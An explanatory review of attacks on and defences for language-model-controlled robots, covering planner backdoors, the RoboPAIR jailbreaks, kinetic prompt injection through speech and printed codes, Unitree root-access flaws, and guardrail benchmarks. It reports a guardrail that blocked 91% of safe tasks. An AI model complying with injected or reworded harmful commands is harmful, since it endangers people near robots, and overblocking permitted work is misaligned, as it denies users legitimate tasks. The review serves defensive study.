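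Searching for a backdoor's trigger is impractical if the tester has to match it exactly. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the word fragments a model reads, there are 2.5 billion possible two-token triggers. But backdoors can also respond to words other than the trigger. When Al Nahian and colleagues gave GPT-2 ten simple triggers of the kind used in earlier attacks, unrelated words set off the harmful plan up to 72% of the time. Triggers the team chose more carefully reduced this to 2.5%. At that rate, adding odd words to 200 requests would still have about a 99% chance of exposing the planner, if the tests were independent. The paper doesn't test this as a defence, and a planner with a single trigger might misfire less often.

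### Detecting and removing backdoors

Removing a backdoor works much better when the defender knows the trigger. Jiao and colleagues tested this on a planner with a word trigger. Further training on clean data cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 58%. Training on requests that contained the trigger, paired with correct answers, cut it to zero.

*TMT* (2026) reports a similar result for VLAs. The researchers trained each corrupt model to move the same way with the trigger in view as it did without it. With the trigger in view, success on the user's task then rose from almost zero to between 92% and 96% for three backdoors, while success without the trigger changed by at most 2.2 points. The training needs pairs of images with and without the trigger, so an owner who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know its trigger couldn't use it.

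Another option is to clean the input. Jiao and colleagues did this for text by deleting the ten most unusual words from each prompt. The word trigger's success rate fell from 100% to 24%, but ordinary accuracy also fell, from 74% to 64%, and each decision took almost eight times as long. The situation trigger's success rate hardly changed, from 78% to 76%, because a description of a trash bin contains no unusual words.

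*TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defends against image triggers by monitoring the model's internal signals. When these look abnormal, the system searches for a small region of the image that, when hidden, returns them to normal, then paints over it. Without retraining, this cut the BadVLA attack's average success rate from 100% to 7% and barely changed the robot's ordinary success rate. Fu and colleagues warn that TrustVLA may not recover the task if the trigger alters the whole image or is an object the robot needs. *When Attention Betrays* (2026) also masks and rebuilds parts of the image.

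*TMT* compares its detector with TrustVLA on seven tasks that were new to both detectors. The table shows the share of triggered runs that each detector caught, then the share of clean runs that it wrongly flagged.

| Backdoor | Effect on the robot | TrustVLA | TMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | Fails its task | 100% / 0.6% | 100% / 0.6% |
| GoBA | Pursues the attacker's goal | 18% / 51% | 83% / 9% |
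| DropVLA | Opens its gripper | 0.4% / 0.4% | 74% / 0% |

TrustVLA performed well against BadVLA but not against the other two attacks. GoBA is probably hard to detect because the robot still moves competently, and each movement could be part of a benign task. An unfamiliar benign task may look at least as unusual to a detector as the attack does.

TMT's results also depend on some luck, because one of its two parts has to detect the backdoor during a familiar task before the other can monitor the right layers of the model. On new tasks, the first part alone caught only 15% of DropVLA runs. In a small trial with GoBA on a real robot arm, the full detector caught every triggered run on two new tasks and flagged no clean ones.

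## Demonstrations on physical robots and reports from commercial ones

A demonstration proves that an attack can work on one robot, with the software and safeguards it had at the time. It can't show how often the attack would succeed on other robots or how often anyone tries it. But tests on complete products can reveal weaknesses that tests of planners miss, such as a Bluetooth connection that accepts commands from strangers.

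### RoboPAIR on three systems

The first widely known demonstration came from the University of Pennsylvania in October 2024. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* adapted PAIR, an attack on chatbots, into an attack on robots called RoboPAIR. In PAIR, one language model writes a request, the target answers, and another model scores the answer so that the first can improve its next attempt. PAIR and other jailbreaks made for chatbots did badly on robots, so RoboPAIR gives the attacking model the robot's command list and adds a model that checks whether the robot could run the commands in the answer. RoboPAIR has up to ten rounds to find a wording that works.

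The team tried seven harmful tasks on each of three systems, five times each, and RoboPAIR succeeded in all 105 trials. The criteria for success varied between the systems.

Dolphins, a driving model from NVIDIA, took recorded video clips as input and produced written plans, such as driving through a crosswalk full of pedestrians. No vehicle moved, so the 100% reported for Dolphins is a bypass rate.

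The Jackal experiments used a physical wheeled robot from Clearpath Robotics, with GPT-4o as its planner, in a university laboratory. A trial succeeded if the robot's actions achieved the requested task, such as entering a forbidden zone. In the published example of a bomb task, which involved no actual bomb, the robot inspected a person at a desk and recommended that spot.

The Unitree Go2, a commercially available four-legged robot, also had to perform the requested action physically. For "bomb delivery", it walked forward one metre and sat down. Most of the movements would be harmful only in circumstances that the experiment did not include.

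The researchers call the attacks on Dolphins, the Jackal and the Go2 white-box, grey-box and black-box respectively. These labels describe the access available more than the access used. Although Dolphins' weights are public, RoboPAIR only exchanged text with the model. On the Jackal, the attacker knew the language model, its standing instructions and the system's design, but couldn't alter the sensors or motor controllers. The Go2 accepted only voice commands, but the researchers got it to reveal its standing instructions, searched for effective wordings on a copy of the setup, and read them aloud to the robot. The attack would have been harder for someone who could only test wordings on the robot itself.

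| Way of asking | Dolphins | Jackal | Go2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 5 of 35 | 1 of 35 | 3 of 35 |
| Request repeated with fewer details of the situation | 35 of 35 | 32 of 35 | 34 of 35 |
| Fixed template | 33 of 35 | 30 of 35 | 31 of 35 |
| PAIR | 9 of 35 | 5 of 35 | 17 of 35 |
| RoboPAIR | 35 of 35 | 35 of 35 | 35 of 35 |

The second row is arguably more worrying than the last. After a robot refused a direct request for a harmful action, the researchers asked for much the same movements but left out what made them harmful. The robots almost always complied, even though the original request was still in the planner's memory. Keeping a history of requests therefore doesn't protect a robot unless something uses that history to judge the next request.

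The 100% figure is less precise than 35 trials on one robot would suggest, because they were five repetitions of seven tasks, and repetitions of a task tend to have the same result. For example, all five plain requests that worked on Dolphins were to ignore a stop sign. If each task counts as one observation, the true success rate for similar tasks is above about 65% with 95% confidence, compared with about 92% if all 35 trials were independent.

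The Go2's planner had a fixed menu of 24 functions, and the researchers could build every harmful task from them. One function switched off obstacle avoidance, which meant the robot would walk into whatever was in its path. A fixed menu limits a planner only if it leaves out commands that disable other protections.

Before publication, the team sent a draft to the three manufacturers and to leading AI companies. The paper thanks representatives of all three manufacturers for their "thoughtful dialogue" but reports no fix. The models in the demonstration are now obsolete, but in 2026 tests by Yeke and colleagues, the method still worked more than half the time on a newer Google planner.

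### Kinetic prompt injection

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, a team called BT6 showed that a Go2 could follow instructions from its surroundings. Antipov (2026), in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека*, reports that the robot's planners were Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 and its successor, ER 2. BT6 used only the robot's standard camera and microphone, without stealing a password or changing any software. The team calls the attack kinetic prompt injection.

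In one test, someone spoke near the robot, and the planner treated the words as part of its situation and chose more aggressive behaviour. The team compared the robot's behaviour before, during and after the speech. In another test, the camera read a printed code containing an instruction to run up to a person in particular clothing and jump. The printed signs that Burbano and colleagues tested exploit the same weakness. UC Santa Cruz (2026) calls their research the first academic exploration of such attacks on embodied AI.

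The headline of Antipov's article says the robot attacked a person, but the text says only that the robot's behaviour changed noticeably after it read the code. The article gives no number of trials or success rate, and it doesn't say which safeguards were on or what software connected the planner to the robot's legs. That software could have rejected an order from the planner to run at someone. The demonstration is good evidence that these planners can confuse what they perceive with what their operator wants, but it is weak evidence of how a finished product with Google's recommended protections would behave.

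BT6 describe three kinds of failure. An outside instruction can make the robot move in ways that conflict with its task or safety rules. It can replace the operator as the source of commands. It can also make the robot ignore, delay or reinterpret what the operator says later. In the third case, shouting "stop" may not help, so a robot needs a way to stop that doesn't pass through the planner.

The team also examined the Go2's built-in software and found a skill named for attacking people and a command that turns off obstacle avoidance. The Pennsylvania team had used such a command almost two years earlier. Antipov doesn't say whether the planner could call the attack skill or what the skill does.

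Tests with other visual tricks support the same conclusion. Antipov (2026) reports in *Одно мутное пятно на камере — и робот с ИИ хватается за нож* that Robocurve tested five AI systems in November 2026, and even the most cautious remained partly vulnerable.

### Control without the planner

The Pennsylvania researchers considered the immediate danger limited, partly because their attacks on the Jackal and the Go2 required physical access. Ordinary software flaws can remove that requirement. In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed UniPwn, a flaw in the Bluetooth connection used to set up Wi-Fi on Unitree robots. It gave an attacker within Bluetooth range root access, or full control of the robot's computer. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reports Makris and Finisterre's warning that one infected robot could infect others nearby.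 INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), the Spanish cybersecurity agency's record of the flaw, lists the Go2 and B2 four-legged robots and the G1 and H1 humanoids as affected.

Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) lists the affected software as versions before 1.1.8 on the four-legged robots and before 1.4.4 on the humanoids. Later versions had new flaws. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes a week that Laflamme and a colleague spent on a Go2 they had bought. They found two ways to gain root access, one of them in version 1.1.11. A button on the robot's ordinary controller could trigger the attacker's code, so the takeover would persist after the first intrusion.

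In August 2026, Laflamme disclosed two more ways to gain root access, this time on the G1 EDU, a version of the humanoid, running software versions up to 1.5.2. One works from Bluetooth range without pairing or a password, as INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) confirms. An attack using it could in principle spread from robot to robot, though Laflamme tested this on only two robots in one room.

Other makers have had similar problems. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) describes flaws in the Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces use, and in Shark's household vacuums. The vacuums are a useful comparison whether or not they use a language model, because a robot with a planner depends on the same kinds of wireless and cloud connections.

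| Robot | What the attacker needed | What the attacker gained | Reported fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree G1 EDU | Bluetooth range, or access to the local network | Full control of the robot's computer | Software released in September 2026, which Laflamme has not checked |
| Ghost Robotics Vision 60 | Access to the robot's internal Wi-Fi | Cameras, steering and the emergency stop, with no login | None |
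| Shark vacuums | A digital certificate taken from one vacuum | Control of other vacuums in the same cloud region, and live video on some models | Cloud permissions corrected in July 2026 |

A safer planner would not fix any of these flaws. Someone with root access to a G1 can send commands directly to the motors, so the planner never receives a request it could refuse. The intruder could also switch off a guardrail that runs on the same computer, or feed the planner false records of the room, like those in the experiments by Liu and colleagues. Ordinary security measures help here, such as checking who is sending a command, and so does a physical stop that the robot's main computer can't override.

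Adding a language model to a robot can also introduce flaws unrelated to how the model reasons. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), the network route into the G1 went partly through its chatbot's upload service, which did not restrict where uploaded files could go. This route would have worked even if the model had refused every harmful request.

*Skynet Starter Kit*, a talk by Qu, Xu and Xiao at a Chaos Computer Club congress, describes using prompt injection on the AI agent in a Unitree robot to gain root access. A more resistant model might have stopped this attack, but it is more dependable to give the agent so few permissions that deceiving it can't expose the whole computer. The same team also used a flaw in Unitree's cloud service to remotely take over any G1 connected to the internet.

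Activant Capital's *Two Ways to Break a Robot* (2026) opens with a demonstration in Shanghai in late 2025, in which a hijacked G1 hit a mannequin over the head after a spoken command. The attackers already had access to the robot's operating system, so the demonstration provides little evidence about whether the robot's planner would have refused, even though it may look like a jailbreak.

Attackers might also be able to compromise robots through software updates. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) records that someone could alter Unitree's update files so that its robots would accept them, though in February there was no publicly documented way to deliver them to a robot through the update process. In August, BT6 reported that they could forge messages during wireless updates, which might provide part of a delivery method.

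A new database suggests that these aren't isolated cases. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON conference, had assessed 1,134 published flaws in robots, drones and related AI software by mid-November 2026. Of 255 flaws specific to robots, an attacker could exploit 167 over a network with no login and no action by the user. The group found confirmed fixes for only 127 of the 255, or about half, compared with 90% for AI software. It judged that 81 could seriously affect physical safety. The database covers only flaws that people looked for and published, so it doesn't show what share of robots is vulnerable. A popular, affordable robot like the Go2 will have more recorded flaws than an obscure one with worse security because more researchers will examine it.

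### What manufacturers have done

Unitree fixed part of the G1 problem in July 2026, before Laflamme published. Its cloud service had been giving out any robot's secret key without checking that the requester owned the robot, and the company added that check. The underlying Bluetooth flaws remained. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reported in August, when the attack was already public, that no accessible guidance from Unitree identified a version that fixed them. Version 1.5.5.0, released on 1 September, reportedly blocks the attack. Laflamme praised the company's security team for responding quickly and received $6,700 in rewards for reporting the flaws.

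SharkNinja, which makes the vacuums, says it "completely addressed" the flaw. It made the change in the cloud, so owners didn't have to do anything. INCIBE's notice on the Vision 60 lists no solution.

The companies' published work on attacks through the planner mostly covers general protections. Boston Dynamics reports limiting the actions that Gemini Robotics could call on Spot. Much like a person using Spot's tablet controller, the planner chooses what to do, and the robot's own software works out how to move. If the allowed actions don't include switching off a safety feature, a jailbreak can't make the planner switch it off. Boston Dynamics chose this design for a demonstration, not in response to an attack.

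In November 2026, Google DeepMind released a public test of robots' resistance to jailbreaks and reported a score of 99.5% for Gemini 4 Argon, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026). The Black Hat demonstration involved two other models. A high score against jailbreaks also doesn't show that a planner will ignore orders it overhears or reads on a sign.

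### Attacks outside demonstrations

None of these reports and advisories confirms that anyone other than researchers has attacked a language-model robot. Exploit Intel reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, gives UniPwn an exploitation status of "poc" (proof of concept), which means that a working example exists but the agency has not recorded active use. CraftedSignal's *Unitree G1 EDU Firmware BLE Authentication Bypass and RCE* (2026) marks the G1's Bluetooth flaw as absent from CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited.

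An alert from the security company Rescana about the G1 flaws describes no exploitation other than the researchers' own, although it warns of "active exploitation" and says researchers demonstrated exploitation "in the wild". Security specialists normally use that last phrase for attacks on real victims.

In the Shark case, many vacuums appeared vulnerable, but there is no public evidence that criminals used the flaw. Over 24 hours, the researcher saw more than 1.5 million vacuum serial numbers in one cloud region, and about 674,000 of those vacuums gave a reply associated with the vulnerable command feature. The researcher took control only of a vacuum bought for the test.

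The lack of confirmed attacks is only weak evidence that none have happened. If an attacker's spoken command made a robot dog run at a visitor, the dog's owner would probably blame a malfunction. Recognising the attack would require a record of what the robot heard and saw, which instructions its planner followed, and which commands reached its motors.

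## Tests of defences

Defences for robots can act on the user's instruction, on the finished plan, on each action or in the controller. Developers mostly report that their defences work well. In October 2026, Wang and colleagues in Hong Kong tested six of them against the same attacks, and several did much worse than their developers had found.

### Filters on the instruction

Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision classifies chatbot conversations, which can include images, as safe or unsafe. It is not designed specifically for robots.

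In *EMBGuard*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to judge from an image whether a proposed action is physically hazardous and to explain why. The 15,100 training examples include safe cases that closely resemble risky ones. For example, watering a plant above a power strip is risky, but watering it with no strip there is safe, and so is moving the strip away. On 329 test images, the four-billion-parameter version of the underlying model judged only 47% of actions correctly before this training. Choi and colleagues report that EMBGuard performs about as well as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with far fewer false alarms. The tests covered ordinary hazards and did not include an attacker.

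In *MADRA*, Wang, Zhao and Zhang (2025) have several language models debate whether an instruction is safe. Another model scores each argument for its logic, evidence, clarity and coverage of risks, and the debaters then revise their answers. If they still disagree after a fixed number of rounds, the majority decides. Half of the 800 instructions in the team's own benchmark are harmless but resemble unsafe ones, such as putting a ceramic bowl in the microwave instead of a metal one. The team reports that MADRA rejected 92% of unsafe instructions while the robot completed 73% of safe tasks. A single model prompted to reason about safety rejected 85% of unsafe instructions, but the robot then completed only 32% of safe tasks.

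### RoboGuard's rules for a particular room

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, describe RoboGuard, which checks plans. The team includes the inventors of RoboPAIR.

RoboGuard starts with three general safety rules, which a language model applies to the robot's current record of its surroundings. In a kitchen, a general rule against causing harm might become "don't start the microwave while there is metal inside". The developers keep the user's messages from this model, so a jailbreak that works on the planner doesn't reach it.

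The model then writes each specific rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, present it as a way to specify a robot's behaviour precisely enough for a program to enforce. The microwave rule could be written as

G(metal_inside → ¬press_start)

where G means "at every step", the arrow means "if … then" and ¬ means "not". A plan breaks the rule if it contains even one step at which metal is inside and the robot presses start. Other operators express order. With U for "until", ¬press_start U inside_checked means that the robot may not press start until it has checked the inside.

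A program then checks the plan against the formulas. Suppose the plan is to put the spoon in the bowl, put the bowl in the microwave and press start. The first two steps are allowed, but the second makes "metal_inside" true, so pressing start violates the formula.

RoboGuard can also repair a plan by looking for a sequence of actions that satisfies every formula and departs as little as possible from the planner's proposal. In this example, it might let the robot load the microwave but not turn it on.

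The logical guarantee covers only the formulas the program receives. If the record of the room omits the spoon, or the language model writes no rule about metal, the program's check will be logically correct but will still pass a dangerous plan.

RoboGuard cut the execution of unsafe plans from over 90% to under 2.5% in tests that included a real Jackal, the wheeled robot that RoboPAIR had attacked. Ravichandran and colleagues report no loss of performance on safe plans.

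### Following the plan through a changing scene

*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as a judge and needs no written rules. Such a judge might miss a harmful plan because the room contains too many irrelevant objects or because the harmful steps are far apart, and PROTEA's design addresses both problems.

PROTEA first cuts the description of the room down to the objects the plan involves. It then goes through the plan one step at a time. The judge decides whether each step is malicious, based on that step, the earlier steps and the current description. If the step isn't malicious, another call to a language model predicts how it will change the room, and the judge uses the updated description for the next step. If a plan has the robot pour bleach into a cup, carry the cup to a table and later serve coffee in it, the description should still record the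 bleach when the robot serves the coffee.

The researchers tested this on household plans that they had altered to include harmful behaviour. In the hardest cases, at least five harmless steps separated the harmful ones. The table compares PROTEA with a baseline in which the same judge sees the whole plan and the full description at once. Recall is the share of malicious plans that the judge caught, and precision is the share of flagged plans that were malicious.

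| Judge | Precision, whole plan | Precision, PROTEA | Recall, whole plan | Recall, PROTEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 81% | 94% | 92% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 75% | 86% | 86% |
| Grok-3-mini | 93% | 69% | 96% | 95% |

Checking step by step only added false alarms for these three judges. They flagged steps such as walking towards a bin, or throwing away clean towels, which is wasteful but not dangerous. PROTEA helped three weaker judges, Llama 3.3, Mixtral and Phi-4, which caught 79%, 53% and 51% of malicious plans when given the whole plan at once. It helped them most when the harmful steps were scattered.

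Precision would be much lower in a real home because almost every plan there is harmless, so false alarms would outnumber attacks. The judge in the published algorithm also doesn't receive the user's request, which may be one reason the judges had the most trouble with plans that throw away keys, wallets or phones. Throwing away a phone is suspicious mainly because the user asked for something else.

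PROTEA checks a predicted scene rather than the real one, so its description of the scene will be wrong if someone puts a spoon in the microwave after the check or the robot drops the cup. In the team's demonstration, a physical arm carries out a harmful plan and medicine ends up in the bin, so the demonstration doesn't test whether PROTEA would stop the robot.

### Checking each action as it comes

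*RoboSafe* (2025) runs the check just before each action. A vision-language model lists the visible objects and their properties, retrieves similar past cases from a memory and writes short logical conditions. Ordinary software then evaluates these conditions. For the microwave, one condition might be that the robot is about to switch it on and there is a fork inside.

A second set of conditions concerns the robot's recent steps. Some require an earlier action, such as removing the fork before switching on the microwave, and others require a later one, such as turning off the stove within two steps of turning it on. The guardrail blocks an action if any condition about the present scene indicates danger. If a condition about the sequence of steps fails, the guardrail inserts the missing step and then returns to the original plan.

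The developers tested RoboSafe on three kinds of agent, all using GPT-4o, with tasks from SafeAgentBench. Without a guardrail, the agents carried out 84.11% of hazardous instructions. RoboSafe reduced this to 4.78%, while success on safe instructions fell from 96% to 89%. Agents still had difficulty with long tasks that had a hazard hidden in the sequence, writing safe plans for 37% of them with RoboSafe, compared with 10% without a guardrail. In two demonstrations on a real robot arm, RoboSafe stopped the arm after it had picked up a knife or a wooden block, but before it could swing the knife or drop the block on a figure lying below.

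*RoboSafe* also reports tests of AgentSpec, which checks each action against rules people wrote in advance. With AgentSpec, agents still succeeded on 91% of safe tasks, but they also carried out about 66% of the hazardous instructions. Fixed rules rarely interfere with safe tasks, but they miss many dangers that depend on the situation.

### Limits in the controller and inside the model

A controller can enforce limits without understanding the request at all. One method calculates the reachable set, which contains every state the robot could enter while carrying out a command, allowing for uncertainty. If R(s, a) is this set for action a in state s, and U is the set of unsafe states, the controller permits the action only if

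R(s, a) ∩ U = ∅

meaning that the two sets have nothing in common. Suppose the planner tells a robot to roll 1 metre towards a stair that is 1.05 metres away. If the distance it actually travels can be off by 10%, it might travel anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1 metres. Some of those positions are past the edge, so the controller refuses, even though the robot would stop in time if it moved exactly as told.

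The Sydney survey by Huang and colleagues describes two systems of this kind. One estimates the reachable sets from data and, while the robot is running, removes unsafe actions that a language model proposes. The other, SanDRA, does the same for driving. The survey gives no success rates for either.

A jailbreak cannot override such a limit in the controller, but the limit covers only states that engineers have defined as unsafe. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) distinguishes action safety (respecting physical constraints) from decision safety (choosing something appropriate to the situation). Pressing the start button with the spoon inside is a safe movement but an unsafe decision. In the Blindfold trial, the arm's safe mode likewise failed to stop the gripper from closing on a toy's hair.

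A VLA may have no written plan to check, so some defences change its internal signals. Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Dict*, find the pattern of activity that corresponds to each of a list of concepts, such as "gasoline" or "knife", and give each harmful concept a weight between 0 and 1. At run time, they calculate

s = Σᵢ wᵢ|zᵢ|

where zᵢ is how strongly concept i is present and wᵢ is its weight. If s exceeds a threshold, the system weakens the most dangerous concepts by 60% before the model chooses its movement. With openly hazardous instructions, this cut the attack success rate on OpenVLA from 84.7% to 7.8%, while ordinary task success fell from 78.6% to 75.8%. Results for π0.5 were similar.

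The defence depends on a list of anticipated hazards. When Wen and colleagues tested it on one benchmark using a list built from another, the attack success rate for a third model was 27.6%, compared with 10.9% using a list built from the same benchmark. The score also adds concepts together regardless of how they relate, so moving gasoline away from a stove could score about as high as putting it on the stove.

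Many of these methods have been tested only in simulation. According to Liu and colleagues, these include SafeDec, which restricts the actions a model can output, and VLSA, which adds a layer of safety constraints to a VLA.

### Six guardrails under the same attacks

Wang and colleagues used 300 unsafe and 300 safe household tasks from SafeAgentBench. They attacked each guardrail with POEX, RoboPAIR and the three BadRobot methods, and ran the plans in the AI2-THOR simulator. If a task had a defined goal state, a program checked whether the robot had reached it. Otherwise, GPT-4o judged the recorded actions. The planner was GPT-4o in the main test and DeepSeek-V3.2 in a second one.

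Without a guardrail, 47.74% of attacks on the GPT-4o planner ended in the harmful state. The table lists the guardrails that received only text, starting with the most protective, and gives the averages over the five attacks.

| Guardrail | What it checks | Bypass rate | Hazard success rate | Time the guardrail adds per safe task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboSafe | Each action | 7.24% | 5.75% | 22.81 seconds |
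| MADRA | Instruction | 22.08% | 13.41% | 9.72 seconds |
| EMBGuard | Plan | 38.04% | 19.62% | Under 1 second |
| EMBGuard | Instruction | 33.07% | 19.72% | Under 1 second |
| Llama Guard | Instruction | 40.00% | 20.10% | Under 1 second |
| Llama Guard | Plan | 44.42% | 21.18% | Under 1 second |
| RoboGuard | Plan | 82.05% | 23.85% | 7.59 seconds |
| AgentSpec | Each action | 80.47% | 35.55% | Almost none |

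Every guardrail reduced harm, and RoboSafe's hazard success rate was close to the 4.78% in its developers' tests. But RoboSafe also stopped 91.00% of safe instructions, and the share of safe tasks that the robot completed fell from 64.77% to 11.33%.

In this test, RoboSafe stopped about 93% of attacks and 91% of safe instructions, so it barely distinguished between them and protected people mainly by keeping the robot from acting. Randomly cancelling 93% of all tasks before they began would have cut the hazard success rate to about 3.5%.

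The second test, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the planner, shows the same pattern.

| Guardrail, text only | Attacks stopped | Safe instructions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| RoboSafe | 77% | 75% |
| EMBGuard, on the instruction | 68% | 18% |
| EMBGuard, on the plan | 60% | 27% |
| Llama Guard, on the instruction | 60% | 3% |
| MADRA | 52% | 6% |
| Llama Guard, on the plan | 52% | 18% |
| AgentSpec | 20% | 4% |
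| RoboGuard | 7% | 3% |

By this comparison, Llama Guard is best at separating attacks from safe requests, although Meta didn't design it for robots. Wang and colleagues also rank it first for both planners, using an average of five measures of protection, usefulness and speed. That ranking depends on weighting the five equally. With Llama Guard checking instructions, a fifth of attacks on the GPT-4o planner still ended in harm, which would be too many for a robot that strangers can talk to.

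MADRA's bypass rate rose from 22% to 48% with the second planner. Wang and colleagues suggest that the attacks differed because the attacker had optimised them against each planner. That can't be the whole explanation, because MADRA's bypass rate for fictional framing, which uses a fixed template, also rose from 30% to 61%, while Llama Guard's hardly changed. Perhaps the models in the debate were different, or their verdicts are unstable.

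### Why RoboSafe blocked so much

RoboSafe's developers used the same benchmark, simulator and planner model and found only a small loss on safe tasks. Wang and colleagues blame oversensitive conditions written by the language model. RoboSafe makes the problem worse by checking these conditions before every action and stopping the action if any one of them is triggered. If false alarms were independent, a rate of 21% per step would stop 91% of safe ten-step tasks.

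The set-ups also differed. In its developers' tests, RoboSafe used camera images to list the objects in view, and the agents included ProgPrompt. Wang and colleagues tested RoboSafe as a text-only guardrail and had GPT-4o write the whole sequence of low-level actions directly. Even without a guardrail, the developers' agents completed 96% of safe tasks, compared with 65% in Wang and colleagues' test. It is unclear which difference matters most, but a guardrail whose false alarms depend this heavily on the set-up would need new tests on every robot.

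### What the delays mean for a robot

Including planning and simulation, safe tasks took 4.45 times as long with RoboSafe, 2.77 times with RoboGuard and 2.67 times with MADRA. The other guardrails changed the total time by at most 15%. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the ratios rose to 20.4 for RoboSafe, 15.05 for RoboGuard and 4.7 for MADRA. RoboSafe's developers had described its delay as negligible, measuring 0.15 seconds with the guardrail and 0.13 without.

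An instruction filter acts before the robot moves, but a guardrail that checks each action may stop the robot only after it has done part of the task. Under the POEX attack, RoboSafe's hazard success rate (4.35%) was slightly higher than its bypass rate (4.01%), so at least a few of the attacks it interrupted had already caused the harm.

### Pictures made two guardrails weaker

Wang and colleagues also gave Llama Guard and EMBGuard the robot's camera view. This weakened both guardrails at both points where they were tried, even though the danger often depends on the scene.

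| Guardrail | Bypass, text only | Bypass, with image | Hazard success, text only | Hazard success, with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, on the instruction | 40.00% | 54.46% | 20.10% | 28.55% |
| Llama Guard, on the plan | 44.42% | 66.11% | 21.18% | 34.11% |
| EMBGuard, on the instruction | 33.07% | 64.07% | 19.72% | 32.37% |
| EMBGuard, on the plan | 38.04% | 66.23% | 19.62% | 31.15% |

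Adding the image also reduced false alarms. When checking plans, Llama Guard stopped 22% of safe instructions without the image and 12% with it, and EMBGuard stopped 31% and 19%. So the image made the guardrails more permissive in general. It also seems to have made them worse at telling attacks from safe instructions, because the gap between the shares of each that they stopped shrank from 34 to 22 percentage points for Llama Guard and from 31 to 14 for EMBGuard.

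Wang and colleagues suggest that a view full of ordinary household objects dilutes the warning signs in the text. Another possible explanation is that the camera often didn't show the hazard. EMBGuard is trained to treat watering a plant as safe when no power strip is visible, so an image taken before the robot reaches the plant would push it towards the wrong answer. If so, a picture taken just before the dangerous step should work better. The result shows that adding one view to an existing check can do harm, not that images are useless to a guardrail.

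### The older attacks compared

The five attacks date from 2024, and how they rank in strength depends on the guardrail. This table shows how often each attack caused harm before filtering, and how often it got past the two trained filters when those filters read only the instruction.

| Attack | Hazard success, no guardrail | Bypass, Llama Guard | Bypass, EMBGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent rewording | 32.43% | 67.22% | 35.45% |
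| Fictional framing | 55.29% | 37.84% | 28.86% |
| Refusing in words but issuing the commands | 48.12% | 24.16% | 7.72% |
| POEX | 53.20% | 56.00% | 28.67% |
| RoboPAIR | 49.66% | 14.77% | 64.65% |

Innocent rewording caused the least harm without a guardrail, probably because changing the description of an act sometimes changes the act. But it got past Llama Guard most often, and with that filter in place it still caused harm in 24.75% of attempts, more than any attack except POEX. RoboJailBench counted a reworded request as a success whenever the model accepted it, which left open whether the accepted requests were still dangerous. These results partly answer that question, because they show that some reworded requests remain dangerous, though fewer than the model accepts.

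RoboPAIR was the easiest attack for Llama Guard to catch and the hardest for EMBGuard. Using both filters might therefore stop more attacks than using either alone, though with more false alarms. Wang and colleagues tested each filter separately.

They also give no results for plain harmful requests, so it is hard to say how much the jailbreaks added. In the *RoboSafe* tests, unguarded GPT-4o agents carried out 84% of plain hazardous instructions and 87% of those with fictional framing, which suggests that the jailbreaks may have added very little.

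Both planners, GPT-4o (2024) and DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025), are old by now. A newer planner wouldn't change how often a fixed instruction gets past a filter, and Llama Guard's average bypass rate was about 40% with both. A newer planner could lower the number of those instructions that end in harm by refusing more often, or raise it by making fewer mistakes.

### RoboGuard at home and away

RoboGuard's developers reported that it reduced unsafe execution from over 90% of cases to under 2.5%, a cut of more than 97%. Wang and colleagues found that it only halved the hazard success rate, from 48% to 23.85%. The developers counted unsafe plans that the robot started to execute, whereas Wang and colleagues counted attacks that reached a harmful final state. Fewer attacks should meet the second criterion, as was the case without a guardrail, so the difference in measures makes the higher rate with RoboGuard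 in Wang and colleagues' tests harder to explain.

Unfamiliarity with the attacks isn't a good explanation either. RoboGuard did worst against RoboPAIR, with a hazard success rate of 29.35%, even though its developers include the people who invented that attack.

The rules and the scenes seem more likely causes. A wheeled robot like the Jackal can do much of its harm by going somewhere it shouldn't, and a rule that bans a place is easy to write and check. The household tasks cover ten kinds of risk, including fire, electric shock and poisoning. To stop a robot pouring water on a laptop, RoboGuard's language model has to identify that danger, and the record of the scene has to include the laptop. Wang and colleagues don't say which rules they gave RoboGuard. If they kept the developers' three rules, these may have been too general to cover so many hazards.

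The repair step may also have worked differently. In the Hong Kong framework, the guardrail reports a violation to the planner, which writes a new plan that may also be unsafe, whereas a plan that a program builds directly from the formulas can't violate them.

RoboGuard's bypass rate of 82% probably makes it look weaker than it was. Wang and colleagues define a bypass as an attack in which the guardrail never intervenes, which would mean that RoboGuard intervened in 18% of attacks, yet harm fell by 24 percentage points. With DeepSeek-V3.2, it apparently intervened in 7% of attacks and harm fell by 18 points. Each intervention can prevent harm in at most one attack, so the bypass count probably includes attacks in which RoboGuard made the planner revise its plan and then allowed the new one. The hazard success rate doesn't depend on how bypasses are counted.

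In RoboJailBench, RoboGuard cut RoboPAIR's success rate by 20 percentage points, about the same reduction as in the Hong Kong study. The similarity may be partly coincidental, because one study counted accepted requests and the other counted harmful outcomes, but both found a moderate benefit rather than near-complete protection.

### Attackers who know about the guardrail

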